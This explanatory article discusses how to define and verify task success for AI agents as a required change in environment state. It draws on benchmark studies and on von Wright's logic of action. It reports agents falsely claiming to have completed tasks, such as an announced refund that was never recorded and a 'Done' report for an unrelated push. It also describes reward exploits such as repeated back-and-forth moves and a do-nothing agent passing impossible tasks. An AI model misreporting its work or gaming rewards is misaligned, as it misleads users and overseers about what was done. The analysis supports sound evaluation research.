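# Specifying task success for instruction-following AI agents as a required change in state

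## Agents, environments and the question of success

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by taking a series of actions and observing the results. An instruction-following agent receives its task in ordinary language, such as "book a flight", "fix a failing test" or "cancel an order". When the agent stops, a person or program must judge whether it completed the task. One way is to treat the instruction as describing a required change in the environment. The agent succeeded if the environment changed from its initial state in the way the instruction required. For years, much of the evaluation of agents worked differently, and some of it still does.

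Take a calendar with three entries in one week:

- "Budget review", Monday 10:00
- "Design review", Wednesday 10:00
- "Dentist", Friday 10:00

The owner tells an agent to move the budget review to Friday, a task that would take a human assistant a few seconds. Even this instruction is ambiguous, because it gives a day but no hour, and a dentist appointment already fills the obvious hour. Suppose for now that the owner would accept any free hour on Friday, and that the agent picks 11:00.

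### The basic vocabulary

The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, here the calendar application and the data it stores. Its *state* is everything true of it at one moment that the task description can express. At the start, the state consists of three entries with their titles, days and hours. An *action* is one thing the agent does to the environment, such as a click, a keystroke or a request to the calendar's server. An *observation* is the part of the state, or the evidence about it, that an agent or a verifier receives. A screenshot that shows Monday to Thursday but cuts off Friday is an observation, though a poor one for this task. The *trajectory* is the full sequence of states or observations and actions in one attempt, from the first screenshot through the click on "Budget review" to the agent's last action.

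The *instruction* is the sentence that sets the task. It may specify actions, goal states or whole policies, which are rules for choosing actions (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*). For example, "Move the budget review to Friday" is most naturally read as specifying a goal state, and "drag the first entry four columns to the right" specifies an action.

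Finally, a *verifier* is the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. A *checker* is a verifier that is a program with fixed rules, such as one that searches the calendar's database for a budget review on Friday. A *judge* is a verifier that weighs evidence, either a person, such as the owner glancing at the screen, or a language model. Both checkers and judges can make a *false acceptance*, which is a verdict of success on a failed attempt, or a *false rejection*, which is a verdict of failure on a successful one.

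Much of this vocabulary has a standard mathematical form. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents a collection of working replicas of websites for testing agents. It defines the environment as a tuple ⟨S, A, O, T⟩ of possible states, actions and observations, plus a transition function T: S × A → S. If s is the calendar with the edited form still open, T(s, save) is the calendar after the agent presses "save". WebArena's T is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. In a shared office calendar, the result can also depend on colleagues' edits.

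*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction between state and observation with a small set of applications for testing agents, including a calendar. The calendar's state is stored in text files that list every event. A checker can open these files, but the agent gets only a screenshot, sometimes with a simplified text version of the page. The agent acts by clicking, typing and scrolling, as a person would.

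### What a verdict is for

Researchers need verdicts, first of all, to score agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a verifier attached, and an agent's score is the share of tasks on which the verifier returns success. When Zhou and colleagues published their 812 web tasks in 2023, their best agent scored 14.41% and people scored 78.24%. The agent's score is long out of date, but any such score also depends on the verifier. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts read the complete records of 496 attempts on four benchmarks for agents that call software tools. The official verdict differed from the experts' in 92 attempts (18.5%), and the rate ranged from 9.8% to 30.5% across the benchmarks. With errors this frequent, a gap of a few percentage points between two agents may well come from the verifier.

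Developers can use the same verdict to train the agent. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes many attempts, each attempt or step earns a number (the reward), and training makes the actions that earned high numbers more likely. Developers can also use verdicts to select the trajectories that an agent learns to imitate. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which describes the training of computer-use agents, notes that a correct trajectory can still be a poor training example, because the agent may have taken a roundabout route or made up details about the user that it should have asked for. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that without reliable verification, "neither evaluation nor training signal can be trusted".

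An error in training is arguably worse than an error in scoring, because the agent learns it. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained an agent that sometimes placed a second order after placing the right one on a replica of Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work. Their verifier, a second model given the same screenshot, assigned a reward of 0 to every step after completion and supplied the correct action, which was to stop. After training, the agent stopped at 97% of the held-out moments where the verifier recommended stopping, up from none. The improvement came from imitating the supplied action, because the untrained agent never tried stopping and the reward therefore had nothing to reinforce. As the paper acknowledges, the 97% figure measures how well the agent learned the verifier's idea of "complete". To measure whether whole tasks succeeded, they used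 a separate checker that read the site's database and did not use the verifier's output.

The third use is to tell an ordinary user that the work is done. Often no independent verifier has checked this message, so the agent's own claim has to serve as the verdict. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) uses the term *false success* for an agent's claim to have completed a task when the state shows that it did not. In one example, an airline agent announces a refund of $686, but the database has no record of it. Across 1,730 failed customer-service attempts by agents from eight model families, false success made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message, a rough method, though human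 labels agreed with it in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

Newer agents still claim success on tasks they have failed. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test in which agents control robots by writing code, compares each agent's closing claim with a verifier's verdict. Agents wrongly claimed success on 15.0% of failed attempts in the set-up labelled Astra, and on 34.2% and 26.8% in two set-ups with Anthropic's Opus. The rates are far higher in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), where four of six text-based agents declared completion at the end of practically every altered run, and between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. The alterations were meant to make the tasks hard, so these figures are weak evidence about everyday use.

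An agent can make real changes and still falsely claim to have completed the task. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) includes a case in which the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work to a new branch of the code and reported "Done". The pull request the user had asked it to update tracked a different branch, so the push did not update it.

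### Matching actions or testing outcomes

*Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (2024) gives the general form of a verifier as a function evaluate(x, a, s), where x is the instruction, a the sequence of actions and s the sequence of states visited (in practice screenshots, and so observations in the sense above). The older practice uses only a. Someone performs the task once and stores the actions as a reference, and the checker compares the agent's actions with it. In the strictest version, which *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) describes as widely adopted, the agent succeeds only if the two sequences match exactly. Comparing actions works on recorded data, with no live environment to maintain, and it shows which kinds of action an agent gets wrong.

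In the calendar task, the reference sequence might be to open "Budget review", set the day to Friday, set the hour to 11:00 and save. One agent follows it exactly. A second drags the entry to the free slot, and a third sends one request to the calendar's server. A fourth follows the reference but first checks what is free on Friday, as a careful assistant would. All four leave the calendar in the same state, but the checker passes only the first. Recording a few more references would not help much, because actions that change nothing, such as scrolling to next week and back, can occur anywhere in the sequence any number of times, so the number of valid sequences is unlimited. Matching is therefore brittle, and the errors this causes are all false rejections. *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (2024) accordingly classes it as a conservative metric, one that assumes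 a single correct sequence when most tasks have several.

Researchers have tried to loosen the match. One version requires only that the reference actions appear in order within the agent's actions, with extra steps allowed in between. This passes the fourth agent but still fails the one that dragged the entry. It also wrongly passes an agent that follows the reference perfectly and then moves the review back to Monday. *AgentLens* (2026) allows more variation by merging several successful trajectories into one branching reference, so that each known route counts as valid and two different search commands with the same purpose count as the same step. This is a sensible way to grade how well an agent worked, but it would be circular as a definition of success, since one must already know which trajectories succeeded in order to merge them.

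Matching can also accept failed runs. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) observe in *Agent-Diff* that the expected sequence of calls does not guarantee that the intended change occurred. In the browser experiments with altered tasks, an agent submitted a return for an online purchase, received a forged success message that the experimenters had planted in the network layer, and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Its actions up to that point were correct, so the run would have passed if the reference ended with the submission.

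The alternative is to test what the agent achieved. Zhou and colleagues argued for this approach, which they called functional correctness. If the task is to place an order, their checker examines whether the order exists, and for tasks that alter a site's data it can read the underlying database. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains how τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, uses a similar method. Its designers still write a reference sequence of tool calls, but only to compute the state those calls lead to. The agent passes if it reaches an equivalent state, even through different calls. In the calendar case, one would run the four reference steps once, save the resulting calendar and discard the steps.

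Practitioners have largely adopted this view. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that checks on the exact order of tool calls are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches the test's designers did not foresee. But action matching is still in use, and *DynSTEER* (2026) reports that methods for evaluating trajectories still rely mainly on a single reference path.

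A check that appears to test the outcome can also depend on the agent's method. A corrected edition of the WebArena tasks checks some of them through the browser's network traffic, so creating a forum post counts only if the checker finds a particular form submission and the server's reply. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) presents an agent that creates the post through the forum's programming interface instead, and it fails the check even though the post exists. The paper went back to outcome-based checks. That choice could raise its own agent's score, but it seems right because the user wanted a post.

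Checking the path an agent takes still has some merit. *A Matter of TASTE* acknowledges that a test of the final state ignores how long the agent took and how it treated the customer. And when an instruction prescribes the steps, completing the task means following them. Outcome tests can also misjudge the outcome. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a simulated customer who asked to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human and returned nothing, but the benchmark passed it because the expected final state was also an unchanged database. Testing outcomes is still the better starting point, but someone has to specify what the outcome must be.

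### What a definition has to settle

There are three common ways to specify task success. A formal specification states the condition for success in a logic or a program, so that a machine can check whether it holds. A reward function scores what happened, and the agent succeeds if the score is high enough. People can write this function by hand or have a model learn it from examples. In the third approach, judgement, a person or a language model reads the instruction, examines the evidence and judges whether the agent succeeded.

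Whichever of them one chooses, the same four questions come up, and the calendar example illustrates each. The first is which change the instruction requires. If the agent deletes the Monday entry and creates a new one on Friday with the same title, it is unclear whether it has moved anything. The second is what to compare the final state with, since a budget review on Friday is no evidence of success if the entry was there before the agent started. The third is who caused the change, since a colleague with access to the calendar may drag the review to Friday while the agent is still loading the page. The fourth is how to tell whether the change happened. The screen may show "saved" when the server has dropped the request, and an agent that sees only the screen will mistakenly report success.

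## What counts as a change, and whose change it is

### The required change as a set of pairs

Let s0 be the environment's state before the agent's first action, and sT its state when the agent stops. The required change of an instruction is a set G of pairs (s0, sT), and an attempt succeeds if its pair belongs to G. For "move the budget review to Friday", G contains every pair in which the budget review is on another day in s0 and at a free hour on Friday in sT. Assume for now that the other entries must stay where they were. If the working day has eight hourly slots, the first at 9:00 and the last at 16:00, and the dentist appointment takes the one at 10:00, an attempt that starts from the example calendar can succeed with seven different end states.

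An end-state criterion is simpler. It is a set E of acceptable final states, and an attempt succeeds if sT is in E. It can also be written as a set of pairs, G = S × E, which combines every possible starting state with every state in E, so it is the special case of a required change in which s0 makes no difference. But a required change G can be reduced to an end-state criterion only if, whenever G contains (s0, sT), it also contains (s0′, sT) for every other starting state s0′.

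The instruction "delete the older copy" does not meet this condition. Suppose a folder holds a March copy and an April copy of a report, and the agent succeeds by deleting the March copy, leaving only the April copy. If the folder had instead held an April copy and a May copy, and the agent had deleted the May copy, the folder would again hold only the April copy, but the agent would have deleted the wrong file. Because the same end state is a success from one start and a failure from the other, no set E classifies both attempts correctly.

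"Rename this file to Budget 2027" has the same problem. An empty file with that name is the correct result if the original was empty, but a serious failure if the original held the year's accounts. To distinguish the two cases, a checker needs the original contents, which are part of s0. The word "this" also refers to something in the starting state.

Many benchmarks need to test only the end state because their designers know the starting state, s0. For a fixed s0, the acceptable final states form a set, {sT : (s0, sT) ∈ G}, which a checker can store and use without looking at s0 again. τ-bench resets its database before every run, so comparing only the final databases is enough. When the starting state varies, as it does in a user's own calendar, nobody has worked out the acceptable final states in advance, so the verifier needs a record of the state before the agent began.

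The definition also leaves open what the state includes. Suppose the agent deletes the Monday entry and creates a new one on Friday with the same title. If the state includes only titles, days and hours, this produces the same pair as dragging the entry, so the agent has moved the review. A real calendar may also store the invited colleagues, their replies and any attached notes. If the state includes these, the two pairs differ, and an owner whose six colleagues had already accepted would be right to complain. Whether the state includes what the owner would miss matters much more than whether the new entry is the same entry as the old one.

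### What would have happened without the agent

G does not specify what caused the change. If a colleague moves the review, the pair (s0, sT) is the same as if the agent had moved it. Philosophers worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright developed a logic of action in *Norm and Action* (1963), a book about obligations and permissions. Segerberg notes in *Getting Started*, a paper on the beginnings of the field, that von Wright was already using the term "logic of action" in that book.

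In *Act and Ability*, a chapter of that book, von Wright takes one state of affairs, p, and two successive occasions. Let p be "the budget review is on Friday", and write ¬p for "the budget review is not on Friday". There are four possibilities:

- ¬pTp: the review was not on Friday and now is.
- pT¬p: the review was on Friday and now is not.
- pTp: the review was on Friday and still is.
- ¬pT¬p: the review was not on Friday and still is not.

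The letter T joins the earlier state to the later one and is unrelated to the transition function also called T. Von Wright calls all four forms "elementary changes", although two of them leave p unchanged. Each corresponds to a set of pairs of earlier and later states. For example, ¬pTp corresponds to the pairs in which p is false before and true after. The instruction to move the review to Friday requires a change of this type.

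Von Wright distinguishes acts from mere changes. He writes d(¬pTp) for an agent's producing a state p, and sets two conditions on it. First, p must be absent at the start, because "one cannot open an open door". Second, p must not be about to come about "of itself", through a natural cause independent of any agent. If a spring pulls a door open as soon as it closes, no one can perform the act of opening it, though one can still close it or hold it closed. Likewise, an agent can preserve p, written d(pTp), only if p would otherwise have disappeared. What an agent does on an occasion therefore depends on what would have happened without the agent.

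Besides acts there are forbearances, which he writes with an f. An agent forbears to do something if it can do the thing and does not. This is narrower than merely not doing it. Nobody changes the weather, but nobody forbears to change it either. With four acts and four forbearances, there are eight ways for an agent to relate to a single state of affairs:

| Before | Without the agent | If the agent acts | If the agent forbears |
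|---|---|---|---|
| not on Friday | stays off Friday | d(¬pTp): produces p; review on Friday | f(¬pTp): leaves p absent; review not on Friday |
| not on Friday | moves to Friday | d(¬pT¬p): suppresses p; review not on Friday | f(¬pT¬p): lets p happen; review on Friday |
| on Friday | stays on Friday | d(pT¬p): destroys p; review not on Friday | f(pT¬p): lets p remain; review on Friday |
| on Friday | leaves Friday | d(pTp): preserves p; review on Friday | f(pTp): lets p vanish; review not on Friday |

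An automatic rule that shifts every unconfirmed meeting to Friday would play the part of the spring in the second row.

An end-state criterion uses only the final state, sT. If the review is on Friday in sT, four of the eight cases in the table remain possible, since the agent may have produced p, preserved it, let it happen or let it remain. A change criterion also uses the initial state, s0. If the review was not on Friday in s0, two cases remain, since the agent may have produced p or let it happen. An agency criterion distinguishes these two by also using sN, the state the environment would have reached if the agent had done nothing.

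The number of possible descriptions grows quickly with the number of facts. *The Logic of Action*, the next chapter of von Wright's book, gives 2ⁿ descriptions of a state, 2²ⁿ of a change and 2³ⁿ of what an agent did or forbore, where n is the number of separate states of affairs. Tracking one yes-or-no fact about each of the three calendar entries gives 8, 64 and 512 descriptions, respectively.

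Much of this difficulty disappears in a closed test environment. If nothing happens there unless the agent acts, then sN is the same as s0, and any change that meets the criterion was caused by the agent. This is an underrated advantage of testing agents on isolated replicas of websites. But in a shared calendar, a verifier has to estimate sN, either from a log of who edited what or by running a copy of the calendar without the agent.

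Von Wright also distinguishes the result of an act from its consequences. The result is the change that must happen for the act to have been done, so nobody has opened a window unless the window is open afterwards, at least briefly. A consequence is something the result causes, such as a colder room. But if a person sets out to cool the room, the lower temperature is the result, even if the bodily movements are the same. In von Wright's account, whether a change is a result or a consequence therefore depends partly on the agent's intention. For an agent that follows instructions, it can depend on the instruction instead. If the instruction is "Move the budget review to Friday", the new day is the result and a free Monday morning is a consequence. If it is "Free up my Monday morning", the free morning is the result, and the agent could satisfy the owner by moving the review to Tuesday.

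### Four hard cases

The three criteria agree on the ordinary case, where the review is first scheduled for Monday and the agent deliberately moves it to Friday, but they disagree on some less ordinary cases. In the following table, the end-state criterion requires that the review is on Friday at the end. The change criterion also requires that it was not on Friday at the start, and the agency criterion further requires that it would not be on Friday if the agent had done nothing.

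| Case | End-state criterion | Change criterion | Agency criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review is already on Friday and the agent does nothing | success | failure | failure |
| A colleague moves it while the agent does nothing | success | success | failure |
| The agent moves it by accident | success | success | success |
| The review is already on Friday; the agent moves it away and back | success | failure | failure |

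**The state already holds.** Perhaps the owner moved the review this morning and forgot. Under the change criterion, no attempt can succeed from this start, because G contains no pair that begins with the review on Friday. The owner would find that verdict pedantic. She wanted the review on Friday and it is there. One could accommodate her by adding pairs of the type pTp to G, which turns "move it to Friday" into "see to it that it is on Friday". That is probably what most people mean by such a request, though not always, since she may have a different budget review in mind. She should therefore care about being told. (Requests that rest on a false assumption raise further problems, which come up later.)

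Test designers should care more about whether the required state already holds at the start. If it does, an agent that does nothing passes, and the task gives no information about the agent. Designers can prevent this by checking that the starting state fails the criterion for every task that requires a change.

**Someone else brings about the change.** A colleague drags the review to Friday while the agent is still loading the page. The pair (s0, sT) is in G, so we cannot detect the problem by comparing the states before and after. But sN also has the review on Friday, so the agent made no difference. The agent did not forbear either. In an example from von Wright, one person has so far forborne to open a window when someone else opens it. At that moment, he writes, the first person loses the opportunity to go on forbearing.

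The owner need not care whether the agent or a colleague moved the entry, but she should care if the agent falsely reports that it moved the entry itself. A developer who trains the agent on the verdict has more reason to object to counting this as a success, because training would reinforce whatever the agent happened to be doing when the colleague moved the entry.

The agency criterion gives the wrong answer if both the colleague and the agent act. Suppose they each send a valid request for Friday at 11:00 in the same second. The review would have ended up on Friday without the agent's request, so the criterion gives the agent no credit. It gives the colleague none for the same reason, which implies that nobody moved the review. Von Wright discusses a similar case, in which two people shoot a third at the same time and either shot alone would have killed him. He concludes that each of them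 killed the victim, individually rather than jointly. He therefore restricts "of itself" to natural causes and excludes what other agents do. Under this restriction, if the victim had died of a stroke at the moment of the shot, the shooter would not have killed him.

However, a verifier cannot simply copy this restriction. If sN leaves out the colleague as well as the agent, an agent that did nothing gets credit for the colleague's work. Comparing states is not enough here, whichever version of sN is used. The verifier must also check the trajectory or the calendar's log to establish whether the agent did anything that could have produced the change.

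**The agent causes it by accident.** Philosophers of action have long discussed this case. Donald Davidson proposed, roughly, that something a person does is an action if the person's beliefs and desires both justify it and cause it. He then raised a problem with his own view. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens, though he never chose to let go. *On deviant causal chains* explains that the climber's beliefs and desires both justify and cause the loosening, but something seems wrong with the causal chain.

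Something similar could happen to a calendar agent that writes its plan, "move the budget review to Friday", into what it has identified as a notes field. If the field is actually the calendar's command box, the calendar will carry out the plan as a command. The plan then causes the change it describes, but not in the way the agent planned. This meets all three criteria. It meets the agency criterion because the review would still be on Monday without the agent, even though the agent didn't move it on purpose.

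Von Wright's distinction between two senses of "can" offers a more practical test than a condition about the agent's intentions, which are hard to establish for people and harder for programs. Somebody who opens a complicated lock with haphazard movements could open it on that occasion, which von Wright calls the "can do of success". The "can do of ability" requires that the person normally succeeds, without much trial and error. Von Wright holds that the open door counts as a result of the person's action only if the person has this ability, so he would presumably reject the verdict of success in the table.

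This seems too strict from the owner's point of view. Her review is on Friday, and nothing else went wrong. She should care about the accident only as evidence about how the agent will do next time. An evaluator can test that without a theory of intention by repeating the task from different starting states, since a lucky route is unlikely to work from all of them.

**The agent undoes and redoes it.** Suppose the review is already on Friday at 11:00, and the agent, told to move it there, drags it to Monday and then back. The second drag, taken alone, is a clear case of ¬pTp, and the agent did it. Over the whole attempt, though, there was no net change. The definition of G compares states over the whole attempt, because it fixes s0 as the state before the agent's *first* action.

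However, comparing only the start and the end can misdescribe what the agent did. Suppose an agent removes a review from Friday and then puts it back. If the review would have been there on Friday anyway, it counts in von Wright's table as one the agent "let remain". His scheme covers a single pair of successive occasions, so an accurate account needs two entries, destroying p and then producing it. This should matter to the owner if the detour had effects of its own. Her colleagues may have received two notices, and somebody may nearly have taken the slot in between. A verdict based only on the day of the review leaves out these side effects. A developer who rewarded every step of the form ¬pTp would have a bigger problem, because the agent could collect the reward repeatedly by moving the review back and forth.

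### When nothing should change

An agent should refuse some requests. If a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a non-refundable ticket and return the money, and the airline's rules forbid it, the correct final database is the original one. The only acceptable pair is (s0, s0), which one could call the *empty change*. An agent that reads the rules, looks up the ticket and declines will produce this pair, as will a program that does nothing.

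Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, measured how much difference this makes. They collected benchmarks from eight AI developers' model announcements and technical reports from January 2024 to March 2025, added benchmarks that had won academic awards, and narrowed the list to 17 widely used benchmarks for agents. They compiled a checklist from these benchmarks, faults reported by other researchers, and their own experience. They then applied it to ten of the benchmarks, giving one point for each item satisfied, and ran experiments to confirm suspected faults.

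The checklist is based on two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* means that the verifier returns success if and only if the agent solved the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks violated task validity, and seven violated outcome validity.

For benchmarks that compare the agent's final state with a stored correct one, Zhu and colleagues set three requirements:

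- The stored answer must include every state that a successful attempt can reach.
- The comparison must cover parts of the state that the task does not concern, as well as those it does.
- The correct state must be complex enough that a trivial or random change is unlikely to produce it.

In the notation above, the requirement to include every reachable state means that the checker must accept the whole set {sT : (s0, sT) ∈ G}. This prevents false rejections, while the other two requirements prevent false acceptances. Covering unrelated parts of the state catches side effects, and requiring a complex correct state makes it harder for an agent to pass without doing the work. τ-bench met the requirements on reachable states and unrelated parts, but not the one on complexity. WebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, had correct states that were complex enough, but their checkers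 looked only at the parts of the state that the task concerned.

τ-bench's failure was large. In its airline domain, 38% of the tasks were deliberately impossible, and the test for them was that the database stayed the same. An agent that returned an empty response at once passed all of them and so scored 38%. In the retail domain, where far fewer tasks were impossible, it scored 6%. An agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 35% on the airline tasks, which was less than the agent that did nothing.

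An agent that always left the database alone would have passed 38% of the tasks, while the GPT-4o agent passed only 35%. This reflects badly on the benchmark, but it also means that the GPT-4o agent changed a database it should have left alone in at least 3% of the tasks. Checking that the database is unchanged can therefore detect agents that give in to customers, but it cannot show that an agent which left the database alone had any reason to.

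Repeating the trials would expose a lucky success, but not one that requires no action. Agents are often scored on whether they pass a task in all of k attempts, or in at least one of k. The do-nothing agent scores 38% on both measures for every k, because it always does the same thing. On every impossible task, it even meets von Wright's criterion for ability, which is that the agent normally succeeds. Reliable success is evidence of ability only where the agent would not have succeeded by doing nothing, and on these tasks the state is already correct without the agent.

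Zhu and colleagues describe the flaw both as a wrong verdict by the benchmark and as a bad task. If the state includes only the database, no change was required and the verdict was correct, because the database ended up as it should. The fault then lies in the task, which an agent can pass without knowing any of the airline's rules. If the state also includes what the agent has told the customer, the task requires a change, because the customer is waiting for an answer and must receive a refusal. The empty response did not make that change, so the verdict of success was a false acceptance. This second reading seems better because it matches what the airline wants from the agent, since no airline would accept leaving a customer without a reply as good service. It also excludes the silent agent without considering what the agent knew.

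Judging success only by the final state of the database does not exclude an agent that refuses everything. This agent tells every customer "I am afraid that is not possible", and on the impossible tasks it is right. Von Wright's distinction between forbearing and merely not doing helps to identify what is missing. An agent forbears from doing something only if it could have done it. *The Logic of Action* accordingly separates two ways of denying that an agent did something. The *external* negation of an act means only that the agent did not do it, which is also true of agents that are unable to. The *internal* negation means that the agent was in a position to do it and forbore. A program that always returns an empty response cannot cancel any ticket, so it is not forbearing when it fails to cancel one. A competent agent that declines the same request does forbear, but both leave the database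 in the same state.

Even forbearance in this sense is not enough for the airline. Von Wright's basic definition does not require the agent to know that it could act. In his stronger versions, the agent knows this, or knows it and decides not to act. Testing whether an agent follows the rules means testing whether it made such a decision, which cannot be determined from the final database.

An agent's ability can show in its handling of other requests. The natural remedy is therefore to pair each impossible request with a nearly identical one that the rules allow, for example by making the ticket refundable, and to give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that does nothing, refuses everything or always gives in will fail every pair. An agent that passes has shown that it can cancel tickets and that the rules affect whether it does. This doesn't prove that the agent made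 a decision, but outcomes can establish little more.

The case is more awkward if the agent gives in and sends the request to cancel the non-refundable ticket, but the server drops it. The database stays the same and the agent passes, although it did all it could to break the rule. Von Wright chose to count an unsuccessful attempt to do something within one's ability as forbearing, while admitting that ordinary usage might prefer to call it "failing to do". That choice is wrong for judging agents, because an agent that tried and failed will probably cancel the ticket the next time the server works. A verifier has to look at the actions to tell this agent from one that declined, so when the required change is empty, there is a good case for checking the trajectory as well as the outcome.

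The easiest safeguard is to run the do-nothing agent. Its final state is a direct measurement of sN, and its score is the share of tasks that an agent can pass without changing anything. Without that score, a high score on a set of tasks with many empty changes is hard to interpret. The checklist by Zhu and colleagues asks designers to report how a trivial agent performs. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, had reported something similar, the results of a search engine. The assessment describes the benchmarks as they stood in 2025, and their maintainers may have changed them since.

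## Instructions that ask for something other than a change

The airline owed the customer with the non-refundable ticket an answer, but its database did not have to change. Many other instructions also require no change to the application. For example, the calendar's owner may tell the agent to find out when the budget review is, to watch her inbox all week, or to apologise to the design team. One can often save the definition by counting more things as part of the state, such as the messages the agent sent, the history of the attempt and what the owner knows. But with enough additions, any test of what the agent did becomes a test of the state, and defining success as a required change no longer rules anything out.

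### What it takes to satisfy a command

A command is neither true nor false, but an agent can carry it out or fail to. In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, that mistake is in the record. Philosophers such as John Searle call this a difference in direction of fit. A report should match the world, while carrying out a command makes the world match the command. Defining success as a required change assumes only that we can check whether what happened matches the command.

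However, knowing what would satisfy a command does not tell us which other commands follow from it. Alf Ross noticed this problem in the 1940s. Every pair of starting and ending states that satisfies "move the budget review to Friday" also satisfies "move the budget review to Friday or delete it", but an owner who gave the first order has not given the second. A test designer can make the same mistake by checking only something that follows from success, such as that the review is no longer on Monday, because an agent that deletes the review would also pass.

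The logician E. J. Lemmon proposed in 1965 that commands prescribe changes. *Imperative change and obligation to do* (Žarnić, 2003) reports that Lemmon wrote a command as !(A/B) and counted it as obeyed if and only if the change from A to B takes place. Under this rule, G is the set of pairs (s0, sT) in which A is true in s0 and B is true in sT. If the review is already on Friday, nobody can obey the command to move it there, which is the result the owner found pedantic.

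Lemmon's notation allows two readings of "do not move the review to Friday". On the strict reading, the review must initially be on another day and stay off Friday. On the loose reading, the agent complies if the pair of initial and final states is outside G, even if the review was on Friday and the agent moves it to Tuesday. Žarnić adopts the strict reading for ordinary language. He also limits commands to two basic forms, producing a state that is absent and maintaining one that is present. Most instructions to a calendar agent fit one of these forms, but "watch my inbox" does not clearly fit either.

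### Activities with no end point

Von Wright distinguishes acts from activities in *Act and Ability*. Opening a window is an act, defined by the window's change from closed to open. Running, smoking and reading are activities, which keep a process going. Smoking may leave smoke behind, but running need not leave any trace, and an agent can run without reaching any particular final state. Von Wright's formal logic covers only acts that change states of affairs, so it leaves activities out.

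"Keep watching the inbox" is an instruction to perform an ongoing activity, so an agent that obeys it does not stop. The definition refers to sT, the state when the agent stops, which does not exist in this case.

*Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) describes Rodney, a program that carried out a user's goals by issuing UNIX commands. The paper lists three broad categories of task, two of which are ongoing. Rodney could watch for events, for example by displaying any new bulletin board post that contained the word "bicycle". It could also enforce constraints, such as keeping all the files in a shared folder readable by the group. Only the third category, finding and manipulating objects, consists of tasks that end. The list is the designers' own, from the early 1990s, so it is weak evidence of how often people ask for each kind of task.

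Rodney's planner, the part that worked out which commands to issue, stopped once it had achieved its goals, so it could not handle an ongoing task by itself. The designers added a layer above it, the goal manager, which waited for an event and then started the required action. This turned watching the bulletin board into a series of tasks, each with an end.

A verifier can divide the activity in the same way. Suppose the owner wants to know within a minute about every message from her boss. Each message then requires a change from a state in which she has no alert for it to one in which she does. To check a whole week, the verifier needs the times of all messages and alerts, so the state must include some history. One missed message shows that the agent failed, but the verifier can never confirm that it succeeded, because the instruction has no end date. If the owner adds "until Friday evening",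 the verifier can give a final verdict.

An instruction to alert the owner when her boss emails is harder to evaluate if the boss writes nothing all week. An agent that crashed on Monday then has the same perfect record as one that watched the inbox throughout. The owner wanted an agent that would have alerted her if an email had arrived, and no record of what happened can show whether it would have. Sending a test message is an easy and fairly good remedy.

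A verifier also needs the history to check an instruction to keep files readable, because the files have to stay readable the whole time. Žarnić treats "keep the window closed" as a command whose initial and resulting states are the same. Comparing those two states works over one short step, but it can miss a failure over a week. All the files might be readable on Monday and again on Friday, even though a colleague could not open one of them on Wednesday.

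### Requests for information

The instruction "Find out when the budget review is" should leave the calendar unchanged. If the state contains only the calendar, the required change is again empty, and an agent that does nothing passes. The natural remedy is to include the agent's knowledge in the state. Petrick and Bacchus describe a planner that works this way in *A Knowledge-Based Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information and Sensing*. It represents its state as formulas about what it knows, and its actions as updates to that knowledge. With knowledge in the state, the request requires a change from not knowing the day to knowing it.

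An instruction to change something can also create a need for information. Žarnić discusses an example from von Wright in which a person must close a window if it is open, but must not keep it closed if it is already closed. On Žarnić's analysis, both requirements can consistently apply to the person only while the person does not know whether the window is open. He suggests that the person is then also obliged to find out.

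An agent can end up knowing the answer to a question and still fail the task. If the owner asks whether the budget review is on Friday, the agent could move the review to Friday and answer "yes". The answer would be true, but only because the agent had made the calendar wrong.

Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues (1992), in *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information*, specified a planning language, UWL, that rules this out. Rodney used it. In UWL a proposition can be true, false or unknown, and the language separates an action's effects on the world from its effects on what the planner knows. Each subgoal carries one of three labels:

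- *satisfy*: achieve the condition by any means, including by observing that it already holds.
- *find-out*: determine that the condition holds, without changing it in the process.
- *hands-off*: do nothing that changes the condition.

Suppose Rodney has to find the file named "core-dump". Etzioni and colleagues point out that a planner without the find-out label might rename the user's paper "core-dump" and treat the file as found. If it then deletes the file with that name, the user loses the paper. One task can need several labels. To count the words in a file, Rodney may make the file readable by any means, but it must find out the file's name and folder without altering them.

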